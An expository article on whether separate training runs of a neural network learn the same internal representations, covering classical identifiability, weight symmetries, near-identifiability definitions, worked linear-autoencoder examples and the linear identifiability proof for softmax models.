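# Identifiability and near-identifiability of learned representations

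## What does it mean to ask whether two training runs learned the same features?

The study of identifiability concerns whether two training runs of the same neural network on the same data produce the same internal representation of the inputs and, if not, how much the two representations can differ.

A neural network is a function built from layers, with many adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Each layer turns its input into a list of numbers for the next layer. Such a list is a representation of the network's input, and the part of the network that maps an input x to a vector f(x) of D numbers is the representation function, or encoder. Researchers who try to explain how networks work search these vectors for features. A feature might be a coordinate that is large whenever the text is French, or a direction in the D-dimensional space along which sentences range from gloomy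 to cheerful.

A training run is one complete training of a network. It starts from random parameters and changes them in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does its task. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave low probability to the word that actually came next. Two runs with the same architecture, data and code can still differ because of the random seed, the number from which the computer generates its pseudo-random choices. In practice, the seed determines the initial parameters and the order of the data. To isolate its effect, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, assembled ten runs that differed only in their seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs behaved alike in many respects, but on two sets of science questions, the multiple-choice answers of different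 runs agreed at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 by the end of training, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The question matters because researchers usually interpret features inside one trained model but intend their conclusions to apply more widely. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, borrows a distinction from older sciences between studies that describe one individual and studies that make general claims about a population. Suppose a researcher finds that head 1 in layer 3 of a language model attends to the preceding word (a head is one of several parallel components that pass information between positions in a text). The finding is complete as a description of that model, but it is probably false of the next run, since the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary and head 7 may do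 the same job instead. The claim that some head in layer 3 does this is more likely to hold. Trott lists several possible meanings of "the same", including the same function, the same position and the same moment of appearance during training. Identifiability theory uses a narrower and more exact notion from statistics.

### The classical definition, and why weights fail it

A parameterized family of probability distributions contains a distribution P(θ) for each setting θ of its parameters. The family is identifiable if P(θ₁) = P(θ₂) implies θ₁ = θ₂, meaning that different settings always give different distributions. If two different settings give the same distribution, we cannot tell them apart, however much data we have.

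Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate identifiability with two models of a coin. The first has one parameter, the probability of heads, and is identifiable because the long-run frequency of heads equals that parameter. In the second, a computer draws a hidden number z from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if z is at least zero. The probability of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ. For example, μ = 1, σ = 2 and μ = 10, σ = 20 both give heads about 69% of the time. Enough tosses would determine the ratio, but because of how the model is defined, no estimation method could recover μ and σ separately.

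Neural networks have the same defect, and a very small one is enough to show it. Let a network have one input x and two hidden neurons, and let its output be

3 tanh(2x) + 5 tanh(x),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that many networks apply at each neuron. The first neuron has incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 3; the second has incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 5. Exchange the two neurons together with their connections, and the output becomes 5 tanh(x) + 3 tanh(2x). The list of parameters has changed, from (2, 1, 3, 5) to (1, 2, 5, 3), and the output is the same for every x. Any network with two differing neurons in one hidden layer fails the classical condition in this way.

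Reed and Marks (1999) point out in *Neural Smithing* that a layer of H neurons has H! orderings, and therefore H! weight vectors that compute the same function. Ten neurons give 3,628,800. With tanh neurons, reversing the sign of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). This doubles the count for each neuron, so ten neurons give about 3.7 billion.

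*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys these symmetries for common architectures. Some are continuous. For example, a ReLU neuron outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its incoming weights by any positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's function unchanged. In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, one can also reorder the attention heads, or insert any invertible matrix followed by its inverse between two of the weight matrices inside each head, without changing the function.

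For some networks, the classical definition works if we ignore differences due to known symmetries. Zhao and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two tanh networks that compute the same function must have the same weights up to reordering and sign flips. ReLU networks have redundancies beyond the known symmetries. For example, a single neuron that computes ReLU(ax + b) outputs zero everywhere if a = 0 and b = 0, and also if a = 0 and b = −1, but no reordering or positive rescaling turns one setting into the other. There is no short general list of such redundancies.

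### From weights to functions

An interpreter probably should not require two training runs to learn the same weights. Someone who asks whether a feature for French will reappear does not care which weights produce it. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) compares representation functions instead of weights, and treats two parameter settings as equal if they give the same vector f(x) for every input x. The motive was reproducibility, since nobody would need to adapt later work to a particular run if every run produced the same f.

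If f is the representation at layer 5, swapping two neurons in layer 2 does not change it, because the later layers receive the same information as before. Swapping two neurons in layer 5 does change it, since this reorders the coordinates of f(x). At the last layer before the output, f can change in many more ways without affecting the network's output. A typical network scores each possible answer y by the inner product of f(x) with a vector g(y) that belongs to that answer. Doubling the first coordinate of every f(x) and halving the first coordinate of every g(y) leaves all the scores unchanged. More generally, for any invertible matrix A, we can replace f(x) with A f(x) and g(y) with the inverse transpose of A times g(y), and the two changes cancel in the inner product. The loss depends only on the scores, so no amount of data can make training favor one version over the other.

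So the definition has to weaken once more, from "the same function" to "the same function up to a transformation of an agreed kind". Roeder and colleagues chose invertible linear maps. To illustrate, they trained a word-embedding model twice with two-dimensional representations, so they could plot the results. The two plots look different, but a single linear map, fitted after training, transforms one into the other.

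The usefulness of an identifiability result for interpreting a model depends almost entirely on the transformations up to which the representation is identified. Suppose that one run represents French text by the vector (1, 0), and a second run has the same representation rotated by 45 degrees, so that the vector becomes roughly (0.71, 0.71). All distances and angles agree between the runs, but a single coordinate picks out French in the first run, while two coordinates respond equally to it in the second. Under a general linear map, even distances and angles can change. If the runs can differ only in the order of their coordinates, every coordinate has a counterpart in the other run, and the researcher only has to find it.

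The classical condition also assumes two parameter settings that produce exactly the same distribution, and its modern descendants assume runs that have reached the lowest possible loss. Real runs stop short of that, and their outputs differ. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured the difference between seeds with the KL divergence, the usual measure of how far one predicted distribution lies from another. The models' predictions converged sharply early in training, then diverged. Larger models slowly reconverged later, but the smaller ones never did. A theorem about perfect runs can therefore show which differences would remain even after ideal training, but applying it to two real models requires further argument.

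### Where the word comes from

The problem is much older than neural networks. *The Identification of Structural Characteristics* (Koopmans and Reiersol, 1950) gave it a general form after economists, psychologists and biometricians had each met it in their own fields. Koopmans and Reiersol define a structure as a distribution for some hidden variables together with the relations that connect these to observable variables. A model is a set of structures. Two structures are observationally equivalent if they generate the same distribution of observed variables, and a model identifies a structure if it contains no other structure equivalent to it. They stated that this question comes before any estimation from a finite sample. It assumes exact knowledge of the distribution of observed variables, which they described as "a limit not attainable but approachable" with very large samples. The phrase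 "identifiable in the limit" in current work on representations relies on the same idealisation.

Two of Koopmans and Reiersol's examples closely anticipate the modern subject, seventy years early. One comes from factor analysis, which psychologists use to explain scores on many tests by a few underlying abilities. Each score is a weighted sum of the abilities plus a part specific to that test, and the weights are called loadings. Koopmans and Reiersol note that, without further assumptions, one can multiply the matrix of loadings by any invertible matrix, multiply the abilities by its inverse, and get the same distribution of scores. The last layer of a neural network has the same freedom. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had proposed to remove this freedom by requiring many loadings to be zero, and the paper works out what pattern of zeros would single out one solution.

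Their other example concerns a straight-line relation between two quantities, both measured with normally distributed (Gaussian) errors. If the quantities are also Gaussian, so is the observed distribution, and five numbers describe it completely: two means, two variances and a covariance. Any slope is compatible with those five numbers. If the quantities are not Gaussian, the distribution has further detail that determines the slope. They added a warning that still applies, which is that researchers should choose assumptions based on what they know about the phenomenon, not because those assumptions make the quantity of interest identifiable.

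Mathematical statistics adopted a simpler definition, without reference to hidden structure. In Casella and Berger's textbook, a parameter is identifiable if distinct values correspond to distinct distributions, which is the definition we began with in the coin example. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) treats this notion and the econometric one of Koopmans and Reiersol as different in kind. Their formulas are similar, since both require a one-to-one correspondence with distributions, but only the econometric version has to assume that one of the structures in the model generated the data. This distinction separates the question of consistency, whether every perfectly trained run ends with the same representation, from the question of correctness, whether that representation matches the hidden variables that produced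 the data.

The term "identifiability" reached deep learning through independent component analysis (ICA), a method for recovering separate source signals from mixtures of them, according to a history by Hyvärinen and colleagues. If the sources are independent Gaussians with equal variances, rotating them doesn't change the distribution of the data, so the data can't identify them. ICA instead assumes independent sources that are not Gaussian, which makes them identifiable up to their order and scale. Darmois and Skitovich proved this in the 1950s, and Comon's 1994 paper made it well known. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that the result fails for nonlinear mixing, where independent samples leave the sources seriously unidentifiable. From 2016 onwards, Hyvärinen and Morioka recovered identifiability by using extra information, such as the order of observations in a time series. Before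 that, according to Roeder and colleagues, identifiability analysis was uncommon in deep learning. Roeder and colleagues extended the argument from models of how data arise to ordinary predictive networks, including language models.

### Other uses of the same words

Three established terms sound relevant to this question but mean something else. One is "identification in the limit", which E. Mark Gold introduced in the 1960s in the theory of language learning. A learner receives strings of an unknown formal language one at a time and guesses a grammar after each one. It succeeds if, after finitely many wrong guesses, it settles permanently on a correct grammar. The definition concerns one learner's sequence of guesses and does not compare different learners.

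Engineers and biologists who model dynamical systems also use the term structural identifiability. *On Structural Identifiability* (1970) introduced it to describe how far measurements of a system's inputs and outputs can reveal its internal couplings. For example, if a substance decays at a rate a × b, even perfect measurements determine only the product, not a and b separately. This is the classical condition on parameters, applied to differential equations. When Nelson and colleagues call a representation structurally identifiable, they instead mean that it is correct, in the sense that it recovers the variables behind the data.

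Practical identifiability, the companion term in that field, concerns the data at hand. *Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling* (2026) describes a common version, which asks whether the present experiment, with its actual noise, confines a parameter to a finite range. Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, recommend testing this with the profile likelihood, which involves fixing the parameter at a series of values, refitting all the others each time, and checking whether the fit gets appreciably worse in both directions. Near-identifiability of representations differs from practical identifiability because it assumes unlimited data and perfect training but still allows the resulting representations to differ by a small amount.

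## How are identifiability in the limit and near-identifiability defined?

The formal statement of near-identifiability is Definition 1 of Nelson and colleagues, which applies to any network that learns by minimising a loss. Its ingredients are:

- P, the data distribution, which is the source of the inputs x.
- Θ, the parameter space, which contains every setting θ that the architecture and any constraints allow.
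- ℒ_θ(x), the loss of setting θ on input x.
- F, a fixed rule that takes a setting θ to its representation function f_θ.
- S, the set of minimisers. These are the settings in Θ that reach the lowest possible expected loss, where the expectation averages ℒ_θ(x) over all of P.
- H, a group of functions from D-dimensional space to itself. A group contains the identity, the inverse of each of its members, and the composition of any two of them.
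- ε, a number that is zero or larger.

The combination (P, Θ, ℒ, F) is statistically ε-nearly identifiable in the limit up to H if, for every two minimisers θ and θ′ in S, there is some h in H with

‖f_θ − h∘f_θ′‖ ≤ ε.

Here h∘f_θ′ means applying f_θ′ to the input, then h to the resulting vector. If ε = 0, the combination is identifiable in the limit up to H. If ε = 0 and H contains only the identity, the combination is simply identifiable in the limit, and every minimiser has the same representation function.

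The map h may differ between pairs of runs, but for a given pair, the same h must work for all inputs. If h could vary with the input, every pair would meet the condition, because some rotation and shift will move any single vector onto any other. The tolerance ε is the same for every pair.

Identifiability depends on all four items together, so it makes little sense to call an architecture identifiable on its own. A constraint on the weights changes Θ, a penalty on large weights changes ℒ, and choosing another layer changes F. Any of these changes, or a change in the data, can affect identifiability.

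### Three groups in one small network

An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses the input into a short vector, and a decoder, which reconstructs the input from that vector. The coordinates of the vector are called latents. In a linear autoencoder, the encoder and decoder are matrices, so we can find all the minimisers of the loss by hand.

Let the input x = (x₁, x₂, x₃) have three independent coordinates, spread evenly over the intervals ±5.20, ±3.46 and ±1.73, so its covariance matrix is diag(9, 4, 1). The encoder f(x) = Wx produces two latents, the decoder V maps them back to three numbers, and the loss is the squared distance between x and VWx.

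The best product VW projects the data onto the directions of greatest variance, by a classical theorem of Eckart and Young that Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) recall in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*. In this example, VW keeps x₁ and x₂ and drops x₃, for an expected loss of 1. The decoder of every minimiser consists of an invertible 2×2 matrix B with a row of zeros beneath it, and the encoder is f(x) = B⁻¹u, where u is the pair (x₁, x₂).

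Suppose first that the decoder is unconstrained, so B can be any invertible matrix. A second run has some other matrix B′, and its representation is f′(x) = B′⁻¹u. Then f(x) = B⁻¹B′f′(x) for every x, so a single invertible matrix converts one run's representation exactly into the other's. The autoencoder is therefore identifiable in the limit up to H_linear, the group of invertible linear maps. If a weighted sum of the latents predicts some property of the input in one run, another weighted sum predicts it equally well in the other, but lengths and angles in the latent space may differ between runs.

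If the two columns of the decoder must also be perpendicular and of length one, then B must be a rotation or a reflection, and so must the map between any two runs. The autoencoder is then identifiable up to H_rigid, the group of rotations, reflections and translations, which preserve all distances. Translations don't arise here, but they would if the encoder could add a constant that the decoder then subtracted. Nelson and colleagues write H_rigid as a subset of H_linear. Strictly speaking this is wrong, because a translation isn't linear, but subtracting the mean from each representation removes the problem.

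Ordinary training often has an effect similar to requiring perpendicular unit columns. Kunin and colleagues wanted to explain how an earlier experiment had recovered the individual directions of greatest variance from a trained linear autoencoder, which should be impossible with a free decoder. They found that the experiment's code included weight decay, a common penalty on the squared size of the weights. They then proved that applying this penalty to both encoder and decoder leaves only rotations and reflections between minimisers. Stretching the latents makes one of the two matrices larger, which the penalty discourages.

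Suppose the decoder is still orthonormal and the two latents must also be uncorrelated. If a run's latents are u rotated by an angle t, their covariance is, up to sign, (9 − 4) sin t cos t. This is zero only when t is a multiple of 90 degrees, so two runs can differ only by a signed permutation (H_σ), which changes the order and signs of the latents. Nelson and colleagues consider this remaining ambiguity generally impossible to remove, because no natural rule determines which latent comes first or whether an object's horizontal position should increase to the left or to the right.

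Requiring the latents to be uncorrelated does not by itself rule out rotations. With a free decoder, a run could use x₁/3 and x₂/2 as its latents. Both have variance 1, so they remain uncorrelated after any rotation.

Identifiability also depends on the variances of the data, even when the network and loss stay the same. If the data had covariance diag(4, 4, 1), the factor (9 − 4) would become zero and the requirement of uncorrelated latents would exclude no rotation. The ambiguity is worse with diag(9, 1, 1), because one run could keep x₁ and x₂ while another kept x₁ and x₃, at the same loss. No function can compute x₂ from x₁ and x₃, so the latents from those two runs contain different information about the input.

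A larger group H makes identifiability easier to satisfy and less informative. In the original example, identifiability up to signed permutations implies identifiability up to rigid maps, which implies identifiability up to linear maps. If H contained every invertible function, any two runs that retained the same information would count as identical.

### A decoder that is almost rigid

So far ε has been zero. It becomes positive when the decoder can stretch or shrink space slightly. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions, and for an orthonormal decoder they all equal 1. We now allow them to lie anywhere between 1/(1+L) and 1+L for some small number L. Such a decoder is the linear case of a locally (1+L)-bi-Lipschitz map, which changes small distances by a factor of at most 1+L in either direction.

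The matrix T = B⁻¹B′ still converts the second run into the first exactly. It applies two such maps in succession, so its singular values lie between 1/(1+L)² and (1+L)². Any invertible matrix factors into a pure stretch along perpendicular axes, M, followed by a rotation or reflection, Q. So T = QM, and Q is a natural choice for h. Since Q preserves lengths,

‖f(x) − Qf′(x)‖ = ‖Mf′(x) − f′(x)‖ ≤ (2L + L²) ‖f′(x)‖.

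The last step holds because M multiplies each component of the vector by at least 1/(1+L)² and at most (1+L)². The largest factor changes a component by (1+L)² − 1 = 2L + L² times its length, and the smallest factor changes it by less. The error is therefore at most 2L + L² times the latent radius, which is the length of the longest vector that f′ produces. For L = 0.1, the bound is 0.21 times the radius.

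Some pairs of runs reach this bound, such as one with latents 1.1u and another with latents u/1.1. The first is 1.21 times as large as the second, and no rotation, reflection or shift can change its size. The smaller run has radius 5.68, so the two differ by 0.21 × 5.68 = 1.19 at the corners of the data. The definition needs one ε for all pairs. Using the largest radius of any minimiser, 6.87, in the bound gives ε = 1.44. This is slightly larger than necessary, because no pair differs by more than the one above.

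This matrix argument does not work for deep networks, because their decoders are nonlinear. Nelson and colleagues also prove a bound for hidden layers in this case, but it depends less favourably on L.

### The worst-case distance

The double bars in the definition stand for the largest Euclidean distance between the two vectors over all inputs, ignoring any set of inputs with probability zero. This is the essential supremum, or L^∞ norm.

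This strict standard limits how much the output of a linear feature detector can differ between runs. If a researcher detects French in one run by computing a weighted sum w·f(x) of the coordinates, the same sum applied to the aligned second run, w·h(f′(x)), differs from it by at most ‖w‖ε on every input that can occur. A small average error doesn't guarantee this. If two runs agree perfectly on 999 inputs in a thousand and are 10 units apart on the last one, their average error is only 0.01, but the ε between them is 10, and that last input might be the one that contains the feature of interest.

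Experiments usually measure averages, because the worst case over a whole distribution is hard to estimate from a sample. Nelson and colleagues, for example, report the mean distance after alignment when they compare real networks. A large mean distance between two minimisers rules out a small ε if the alignments they tried were the best available, but a small mean doesn't establish a small ε.

Even the worst-case norm does not constrain how a model represents inputs of probability zero. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained small transformers on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, then gave them prompts such as "abaa", which no such string can begin with. An ordinarily trained model still balanced the a's and b's in 43.7% of its completions. Two others were trained with an extra loss term, one to encourage this behaviour and one to discourage it.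 They reached the same test loss but behaved very differently on such prompts. The experiment concerned outputs, but two runs may likewise represent an input in unrelated ways, even with ε = 0, if the data distribution never produces it.

### What "in the limit" assumes

"In the limit" means with unlimited data and perfect training. The definition captures unlimited data through the expected loss, which averages over all of P, and perfect training through S, which excludes runs that stopped early or settled in a local minimum that is not global. Nelson and colleagues leave finite samples and imperfect optimisation to future work.

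The definition does not assume that the model correctly describes how the data arose. In the autoencoder example, the data have three independent coordinates and the model has room for only two, so its loss never falls below 1, but its latents are still identifiable. Nelson and colleagues make the same point with linear regression. Suppose that x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that y = x² plus some noise. No straight line describes this relation, but the line y = x − 1/6 has a lower expected squared error than any other. Every perfect run of linear regression finds this line, so its slope and intercept are identifiable in the limit, even though neither was used to generate y.

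Identifiability in this sense concerns only the parameter settings in S, at the bottom of the loss surface, whereas the classical definition compares all pairs of settings, good or bad. Two settings that do the task equally badly can therefore have unrelated representations without violating identifiability, because neither belongs to S. Reizinger and colleagues similarly describe identifiability in machine learning as a guarantee that the test loss has a unique minimiser. They consider this useful because researchers can then reason about the minimiser's properties even if no actual run reaches it.

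### How large is a large epsilon?

A value of ε means very little by itself. If no minimiser produces a vector longer than R, then any two minimisers' representations are within 2R of each other without any alignment, so the network is 2R-nearly identifiable whatever it has learned. If h can be a linear map, it can shrink the second representation almost to a point, which leaves an error barely above R. An error close to R under linear alignment therefore amounts to complete failure.

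For this reason, ε needs to be compared with the size of the representation. Nelson and colleagues divide their measured errors by the latent diameter, the greatest distance between any two vectors in the representation. In the autoencoder example with L = 0.1, the largest diameter is 13.7, so ε = 1.44 is about 10.5% of it. The same error is about 21% of the radius, so published figures are easy to misread if one forgets whether they use the diameter or the radius. The diameter also depends on extreme inputs, and a single input whose vector lies ten times further out than the rest would make every relative error look much smaller.

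Two runs can match to within a small fraction of the diameter even if one of them lacks a feature. Suppose the first run has two latents that vary as widely as x₁ and x₂, and a third that is 0.5 for French text and 0 otherwise. The diameter is about 12.5. A second run that doesn't encode French at all could still match the first to within 0.5, or 4% of the diameter. An interpreter who cares about French would need ε to be small compared with the variation due to that feature, which is a much stronger requirement.

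If the scale of the representation is arbitrary, rescaling the latents also rescales the error. In the earlier data with covariance diag(9, 1, 1), one run keeps x₁ and x₂ and another keeps x₁ and x₃. No linear map of the second run predicts x₂ better than a constant zero would, so the error is at least 1.73. With a free decoder, the first run could also multiply its latents by 100 and let the decoder divide by 100. That setting is a minimiser too, and its error is at least 173. The factor could also be a million, so no ε is large enough.

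In general, if c·f is a minimiser whenever f is, for every positive c, then multiplying f by c multiplies the best-fit error by c, because H_linear contains c·h whenever it contains h. A fixed ε can bound the error for every c only if the best-fit error for f is zero. So near-identifiability up to linear maps differs from exact identifiability only when something limits the scale, such as a constraint, a penalty, or a normalisation step after training. Nelson and colleagues accordingly assume a bounded latent diameter in the theorem that starts from near-identifiability up to linear maps.

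### Near matches do not chain

Exact identifiability sorts representations into classes. If f matches f′ up to a map in H, and f′ matches f″, then f matches f″, because H contains the composition of the two maps. Near matches between f and f′ and between f′ and f″ don't guarantee one between f and f″. Take three runs with latents u, 1.1u and 1.21u, and let R be the radius of the first. Under rigid maps, the first and second differ by 0.10R, the second and third by 0.11R, and the first and third by 0.21R. With a tolerance of 0.11R, the first and third don't match, although each matches the second.

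Under rigid maps the damage is limited, since errors at worst add. If h aligns f′ with f, and h′ aligns f″ with f′, then

‖f − h∘h′∘f″‖ ≤ ‖f − h∘f′‖ + ‖h∘f′ − h∘h′∘f″‖,

and the last term equals ‖f′ − h′∘f″‖, because h preserves distances. If ten runs each lie within ε of one reference run, any two of them are therefore within 2ε of each other. Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, prove the corresponding result for a distance summed over a sample of inputs. If the allowed maps form a group and preserve distances, the distance that remains after the best alignment is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality.

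Linear maps satisfy the first of these conditions but fail the second. If h stretches some direction tenfold, it can also stretch the error between f′ and f″ tenfold, and the total error may reach 11ε. The error of predicting f from f′ also generally differs from the error of predicting f′ from f. Williams and colleagues restore both properties by whitening each representation (rescaling it so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1) and then aligning the results by rotation or reflection. Whitening turns every minimiser of the free autoencoder into a rotated or reflected copy of (x₁/3, x₂/2).

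Definition 1 has to impose its condition on every pair of minimisers, because if one minimiser nearly matches a second and the second nearly matches a third, the first may still not nearly match the third.

### When there are no minimisers

If S is empty, a condition on every pair in S holds automatically, and S can be empty under a very common kind of training. A classifier typically turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every label a probability above zero, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label. Suppose each input has one certain label. With two labels, a classifier whose correct score leads by 5 has a loss of about 0.007, and doubling the lead to 10 reduces the loss to about 0.00005. A larger lead always lowers the loss, but no finite lead brings it to zero. If the network can fit every label and scale up its scores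 without limit, no setting minimizes the loss, so S is empty. The network then satisfies Definition 1 for every group and every ε, including zero, regardless of how its runs behave.

Nelson and colleagues exclude this case in their treatment of classifiers and language models by assuming that a minimiser exists. This requires every label to have positive probability given almost every input. They argue that language models meet the condition as long as any token (a word or piece of a word) might come next in any context. This is a reasonable idealisation of language, though many continuations must be so improbable that the minimiser has extreme scores, far from where real training stops. The condition fits image datasets with one fixed label per picture much less well. Weight decay restores a minimiser there, because the penalty on very large weights outweighs the reduction they bring in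 the original loss. But it also changes the loss being minimised, so a theorem about the unpenalised loss need not apply.

The loss can also have no minimiser on a finite training set but have one on the full distribution. Most long passages in a training corpus occur only once, with a single continuation, so the loss on the corpus keeps falling as the model assigns that continuation a probability closer to 1. The expected loss over all possible text does not keep falling in this way if several continuations are possible.

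### Runs that are only nearly optimal

Definition 1 assumes that runs reach the minimum loss exactly, and it allows their representations to differ slightly. Real runs stop at a loss slightly above the minimum, so they meet this premise only approximately. The tolerance ε covers only the difference between representations, which is independent of the excess loss.

The autoencoder shows how much identifiability in the limit and near-identifiability can differ. In *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020) studied weight decay with a different strength for each latent. This breaks the rotational symmetry, because the loss is lowest when the latent with the weakest penalty encodes the direction of greatest variance. They proved that the exact minimisers differ only in the signs of their latents, so the model is identifiable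 up to signed permutations with ε = 0.

For the data with covariance diag(9, 4, 1) and penalty strengths of 0.01 and 0.02, the minimum total loss is about 1.06. Rotating the latents by 45 degrees, with a matching change to the decoder, leaves the reconstruction unchanged and raises the penalty by only 0.00004. A run that stopped there would have nearly the minimum loss, but its latents would be equal mixtures of the ones at the minimum, and the best signed permutation would leave an error of about 4.8, more than three quarters of the radius. Bao and colleagues found the same problem in training. Gradient descent quickly found the right two-dimensional subspace, then moved slowly along a nearly flat valley towards the right rotation, and the training and validation loss barely reflected the remaining error.

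A premise that holds only approximately sometimes does less harm. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) analyses a method that trains an encoder to give similar vectors to two related views of the same thing, such as neighbouring video frames, while keeping the vectors close to a standard Gaussian distribution. In the paper's model, independent Gaussian variables z produce the data, and each variable has correlation ρ between the two views. An encoder that is linear in z preserves this correlation, while quadratic distortions reduce it to ρ² and higher ones reduce it further. Departures from linearity therefore increase the loss by an amount that depends on the gap ρ − ρ².

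Their theorem assumes that the similarity loss exceeds its optimum by δ and that the covariance of the encoder's vectors differs from the identity matrix by at most ε. The mean squared distance from the vectors to a rotated or reflected copy of z is then at most D + (ε + D)², where D = δ/(2ρ(1−ρ)). For ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0, D is 0.1 and the bound is 0.11. If ρ is close to 1, distortions barely increase the loss and the bound becomes weak. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) has a similar theorem for models that also take actions into account, and its bound also weakens as the gap narrows. Both theorems bound the average error rather than the worst case, and they compare one run with the true hidden variables. They still constrain pairs of runs, because two runs that are each close to a rotated or reflected copy of z must be close to each other after a rotation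 or reflection.

The meaning of ε varies across this literature. In the theorem just described, it measures a defect of the training run. Reizinger and colleagues call a property of a distribution ε-non-identifiable if another distribution within a KL divergence of ε lacks the property, so ε is again part of the premise. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure*, use ε for an error in the conclusion, but measure that error against the true hidden variables. They allow any smooth invertible map, so even ε = 0 would preserve neither directions nor distances.

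A definition could allow both kinds of slack by replacing S with the set of settings whose expected loss is within some η of the minimum. One could then study how fast the smallest valid ε grows with η. In the unevenly penalised autoencoder, it rises from zero at η = 0 to at least 4.8 at η = 0.00004. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that, for classifiers with one certain label per input, two models can both have loss arbitrarily close to zero while their representations remain far from any linear match.

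## Which models are exactly identifiable, and up to what?

The main exact result concerns models that end in a softmax layer. Roeder and colleagues proved in 2020 that if two such models give the same probabilities, their last-layer representations are equal up to an invertible linear map, as long as the labels are varied enough.

### The softmax model

In a softmax model, the vector f(x) is the embedding of the input x, and g(y) is the unembedding of the answer y. Their inner product f(x)·g(y) is the logit of y. The model turns logits into probabilities by

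p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x),

where the normalising term Z(x) is the sum of exp(f(x)·g(y′)) over all candidate answers y′.

Many familiar networks have this form. In an image classifier, f is everything up to the last hidden layer, and the final weight matrix contains one vector g(y) per class. In a language model such as GPT-2, x is the preceding text and y is the next token. BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words of a sentence, also qualifies. Some contrastive learners, which pick the right partner for an input from a set of candidates, qualify too. For example, Contrastive Predictive Coding (CPC) embeds one patch of an image and picks out a neighbouring patch from among distractors, using a neural network for g. Roeder and colleagues exclude the word-embedding method Word2Vec, however, because it applies a further nonlinear function to the score.

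### The proof

Suppose that two runs, (f, g) and (f′, g′), give the same probability to every answer for every input. Choose one label y₀ as a reference. In the first run,

log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)),

because log Z(x) occurs in both terms on the left and cancels. The second run has the same probabilities, so it has the same log-ratios:

f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

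Now write this equation for D different labels y₁, …, y_D. Let L be the D×D matrix whose columns are the differences g(yᵢ) − g(y₀), and let L′ be the corresponding matrix for the second run. The D equations become

L′ᵀ f′(x) = Lᵀ f(x).

If both matrices are invertible, then f′(x) = A f(x), where A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ is also invertible. Since A depends only on the label vectors, the same A works for every input. The proof's only assumption about f is that its output enters the logits through an inner product, so f can be a network of any depth and architecture.

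Here is an example with D = 2 and three labels:

| Label | g in the first run | g′ in the second run |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| dog | (2, 1) | (2, 0) |
| horse | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |

Suppose the first run represents a certain photograph by f(x) = (2, 1). The logits are 3 for cat, 5 for dog and 4 for horse, which give probabilities of about 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The log-ratios to cat are 2 for dog and 1 for horse. In the second run, the difference vectors are (2, 0) and (1, 1), so the two coordinates of f′(x) must satisfy

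2f′₁ = 2 and f′₁ + f′₂ = 1.

The only solution is f′(x) = (1, 0), so the logits are now 0, 2 and 1, and the probabilities are the same as before. For a general photograph, the equations give f′₁ = f₁/2 and f′₂ = f₂ − f₁/2, so A has rows (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 1).

A second photograph has the vector (0, 1) in both runs. The two photographs' vectors are 2 units apart at an angle of 63 degrees in the first run, but 1.41 units apart at right angles in the second. So the theorem doesn't justify comparing distances or angles between runs.

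A slightly weaker rule holds for the label vectors. Roeder and colleagues state that g′(y) = B g(y) for some invertible matrix B, but the example contradicts this, since no invertible matrix maps (1, 1), the vector for cat, to (0, 0). Adding the same vector to every g(y) shifts all of an input's logits equally, so the probabilities don't change. Nielsen and colleagues prove a corrected version, in which only the differences between label vectors are linearly related, by the inverse transpose of A.

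Small changes to the model can change how far f is identifiable. Many classifiers add a constant bias to each label's logit. Changing these biases can offset a shift of the embeddings, so f is then identifiable only up to a linear map plus a shift. In some contrastive learners, the same encoder embeds both the input and the candidates. Differences between embeddings must then transform both by A and by its inverse transpose, so the two matrices are equal. A is therefore a rotation or reflection, which preserves distances between embeddings.

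### Why there must be more labels than dimensions

To invert L, we need D linearly independent label differences, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This requirement is the core of the diversity condition. K labels give at most K − 1 independent differences, so K must be at least D + 1. Nelson and colleagues say in their appendix that D labels can be enough, but that is one too few.

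Roeder and colleagues require both L and L′ to be invertible. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) constrains only one of the two models, but requires its embeddings and its label differences to each span the whole D-dimensional space. The requirement on embeddings ensures that the map between the models is invertible, because a map that lost a dimension could not produce embeddings that span the space.

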